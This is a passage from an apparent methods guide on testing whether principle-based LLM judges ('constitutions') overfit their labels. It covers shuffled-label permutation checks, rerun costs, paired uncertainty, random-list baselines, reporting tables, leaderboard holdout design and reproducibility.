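- It doesn't correct for earlier choices. If the team designed the pipeline after seeing results on the same labels, Alve recommends a new test set or a plan registered in advance.
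- It doesn't show that the principles help the judge. A judge that ignored them would still match real labels better than shuffled ones, so the team counts surviving principles instead of using the judge's agreement.

The number of passes on shuffled labels also doesn't estimate the constitution's optimism, because that optimism depends on how much the real candidates differ in quality.

#### What the reruns cost

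Clifford and colleagues used about 100 model calls per run to propose principles, 10,000 to apply them to pairs and 1,000 to execute the constitution. They estimate that all 350,000 calls behind their results cost $250. At the same rate, one rerun of the household pipeline would take about 21,000 calls and cost $15. Nineteen reruns would cost just under $300, and 99 about $1,500. Longer responses or a more expensive model could multiply these figures.

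One version of this test needs no new model calls. The model votes without seeing the labels, so a team can reuse its stored votes with shuffled labels. If the team tests a fixed pool of principles once, on pairs that nobody used to write them, it can shuffle the selection labels thousands of times and recount the agreement each time. The household team can do this for its first 100 candidates, but it needs the full rerun for the 40 revised versions because the selection labels influenced which principles the model revised.

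### Comparing the constitution with simpler alternatives

When the constitution is final, the team opens the test set. The judge agrees with 70.0% of the 900 labels when it uses the constitution and 67.0% when it uses no principles.

Because both scores come from the same pairs, the team should calculate the uncertainty of the difference pair by pair, as Miller recommends. Suppose that the constitution corrects 81 of the judge's mistakes and introduces 54 new ones. The two versions then differ in correctness on 15% of pairs, and the difference of 3.0 points has a standard error of

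√((0.15 − 0.03²) / 900) ≈ 1.3 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points. If the team treated the scores as coming from separate sets of pairs, the interval would run from −1.3 to 7.3 and include zero. To allow for shared prompts, the team can average the two differences for each prompt and calculate the standard error across the 450 prompts. If the two differences have a correlation of 0.2, the interval becomes 0.2 to 5.8.

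The team also tests five lists of 20 principles drawn at random from the 140 candidates. They average 67.4%, so most of the gain came from choosing good principles. Without this comparison, the team might mistake the effect of having any list for the effect of selection. Kawabata and Sugawara found that randomly chosen rubrics raised one judge's agreement from 61.0% to 62.4% and lowered another's from 50.3% to 48.3%.

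*RubricBench* (2026) compares model-generated rubrics with the judge's direct verdict, and adds human-written rubrics as an upper bound. The household team could ask colleagues to write 20 principles without seeing any labels. If that list did as well as the selected one, the labels would have added little.

Revisions to a constitution need their own comparison. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which five judges disagreed most, and made the same kind of edits to an equal number of randomly chosen parts. On one of three data sets, the targeted edits made the judges more consistent with each other than the random edits did, so a team that measured only consistency would have counted them as a success. But agreement with people was slightly lower with the targeted edits on all three data sets, although each difference could be due to chance.

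### What to report

Several of the pipelines described earlier report a headline score but few of the facts needed to interpret it. The household team publishes the following:

| Item | In the invented project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 440 written, 140 tested | More candidates give more chances of a lucky score |
| Selection rule | 10% coverage, 55% agreement, then the top 20 by net votes | Nobody can rerun or correct for an unknown rule |
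| Looks at each data set | Selection set twice, test set once | Each look can shape later principles |
| Coverage counts | 152 to 1,110 selection pairs per principle | A high score on a few pairs is weak evidence |
| Agreement on selection pairs | 71.8% | Readers need it to estimate optimism |
| Agreement on fresh pairs | 70.0%, with a margin of 3.3 points | It is the fair estimate for new pairs from the same source |
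| Executor and model versions | Exact versions and prompts for writing, voting and judging | The same principles can give different decisions with another model |
| Discarded principles | All 120, with their votes | Others can recalculate the selection and estimate how much luck it involved |

The team also reports how it split the data and the results of the comparisons above. The optimism estimate of 1.8 points is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 6 points. Selection and test agreement come from different pairs, so the team can't use paired differences. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence that the constitution didn't overfit.

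The team should count every time it looks at results, starting on the first day. Clifford and colleagues estimate that developing their whole paper cost about $1,500 in model calls, six times what the published results cost. Some of the extra spending probably went to debugging, but a team that starts its log late cannot reconstruct which earlier results influenced its choices.

### A version for benchmark maintainers

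A benchmark's maintainers can split their data but can't control how developers use it. With 3,000 items, for example, they could publish 1,000 with labels for development, keep 1,000 private for the leaderboard and hold the last 1,000 in reserve.

Keeping the labels private prevents developers from training on them or secretly testing many versions against them. Ideally, the maintainers run submitted models on their own machines, because a company that receives the items over a network could store the prompts and responses, though not the labels.

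The maintainers should also limit what each submission reveals. They could follow the Ladder's rule, which gives a new score only for a clear improvement, and leave out scores by category. REUSE, by Sun and colleagues, reveals only whether a submission was accepted. It also favors developers who choose among their candidates before submitting, because testing more candidates on the private items raises the improvement needed to pass. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, a change in round 20 had to be about 8.9 points better to pass reliably if each round tested one candidate, and 10.6 points better if each round tested eight. Either threshold would be too strict for a leaderboard where top models differ by a point or less. Most maintainers would do better to use a looser rule and check its results on the reserve items.

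Even private items become less useful over time, so the maintainers need to replace them, perhaps every year. To make the old and new sets comparable, they should create all 3,000 items with the same procedure and divide them at random. When they start using the reserve, they can score older models on both sets. If scores drop more for models with many earlier submissions than for models with none, overfitting is a likely cause. New material remains unusual in reward-model benchmarks. Of the eight earlier benchmarks that Malik and colleagues compared, only one used unseen prompts.

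Finally, the leaderboard should show how many variants each developer submitted, including any it chose not to publish, so that readers can judge how much of the best score may be due to luck. Developers can still test any number of versions on the public items. The maintainers could ask how many they tested, but couldn't verify the answer.

### Cost, scarce labels and reproducibility

The plan's main cost is labels, since 900 of the 3,000 are used only for the final measurement. Model calls cost less. Testing the constitution, the bare judge and five random lists on 900 pairs in both orders takes 12,600 calls, or about $10 at the rate above. A team that cannot afford 19 shuffled runs could do five, which is too few for a small p-value but enough to estimate roughly how many principles pass by chance.

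With only 300 labeled pairs, a test set of 90 has a margin of error of 9.5 points, too wide to detect most improvements. The team could start from principles written without labels, so that it doesn't need to set pairs aside for proposing them. It could also skip the test set and use the permutation check, which works without held-out data. Alve applied the check to real studies of depression, using scores on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.93 in a study of 55 people was clear evidence of a real relationship (p = 0.005), but a score of 0.64 in a study of 38 people, only seven of them with depression, was not (p = 0.17).

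A team that skips the test set can't estimate how well its constitution would agree with labels on new pairs, so it should claim only to describe the labels it has, as Findeis and colleagues did for individual Chatbot Arena users. If the team can collect a few more labels later, it should use them for testing. Hu and Tang calculate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred unused items, though far fewer can reveal a badly inflated result.

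Secret test data and changing models also make results harder to reproduce. A constitution team can solve the first problem by publishing its test set with the result, since it should not reuse those pairs for a final test anyway. Leaderboard maintainers can publish items when they retire them, so anyone can check the old scores. Changing models are harder to deal with, because a provider may withdraw the judge and a rerun will rarely produce the same principles. Saved outputs help in both cases. *Agreement Without Alignment* promises to release its code, final rubrics, item identifiers and judge scores. Kirin could correct the evaluator's accuracy from 95.2% to 64.7% without retraining it, because the old versions of the model had been saved.
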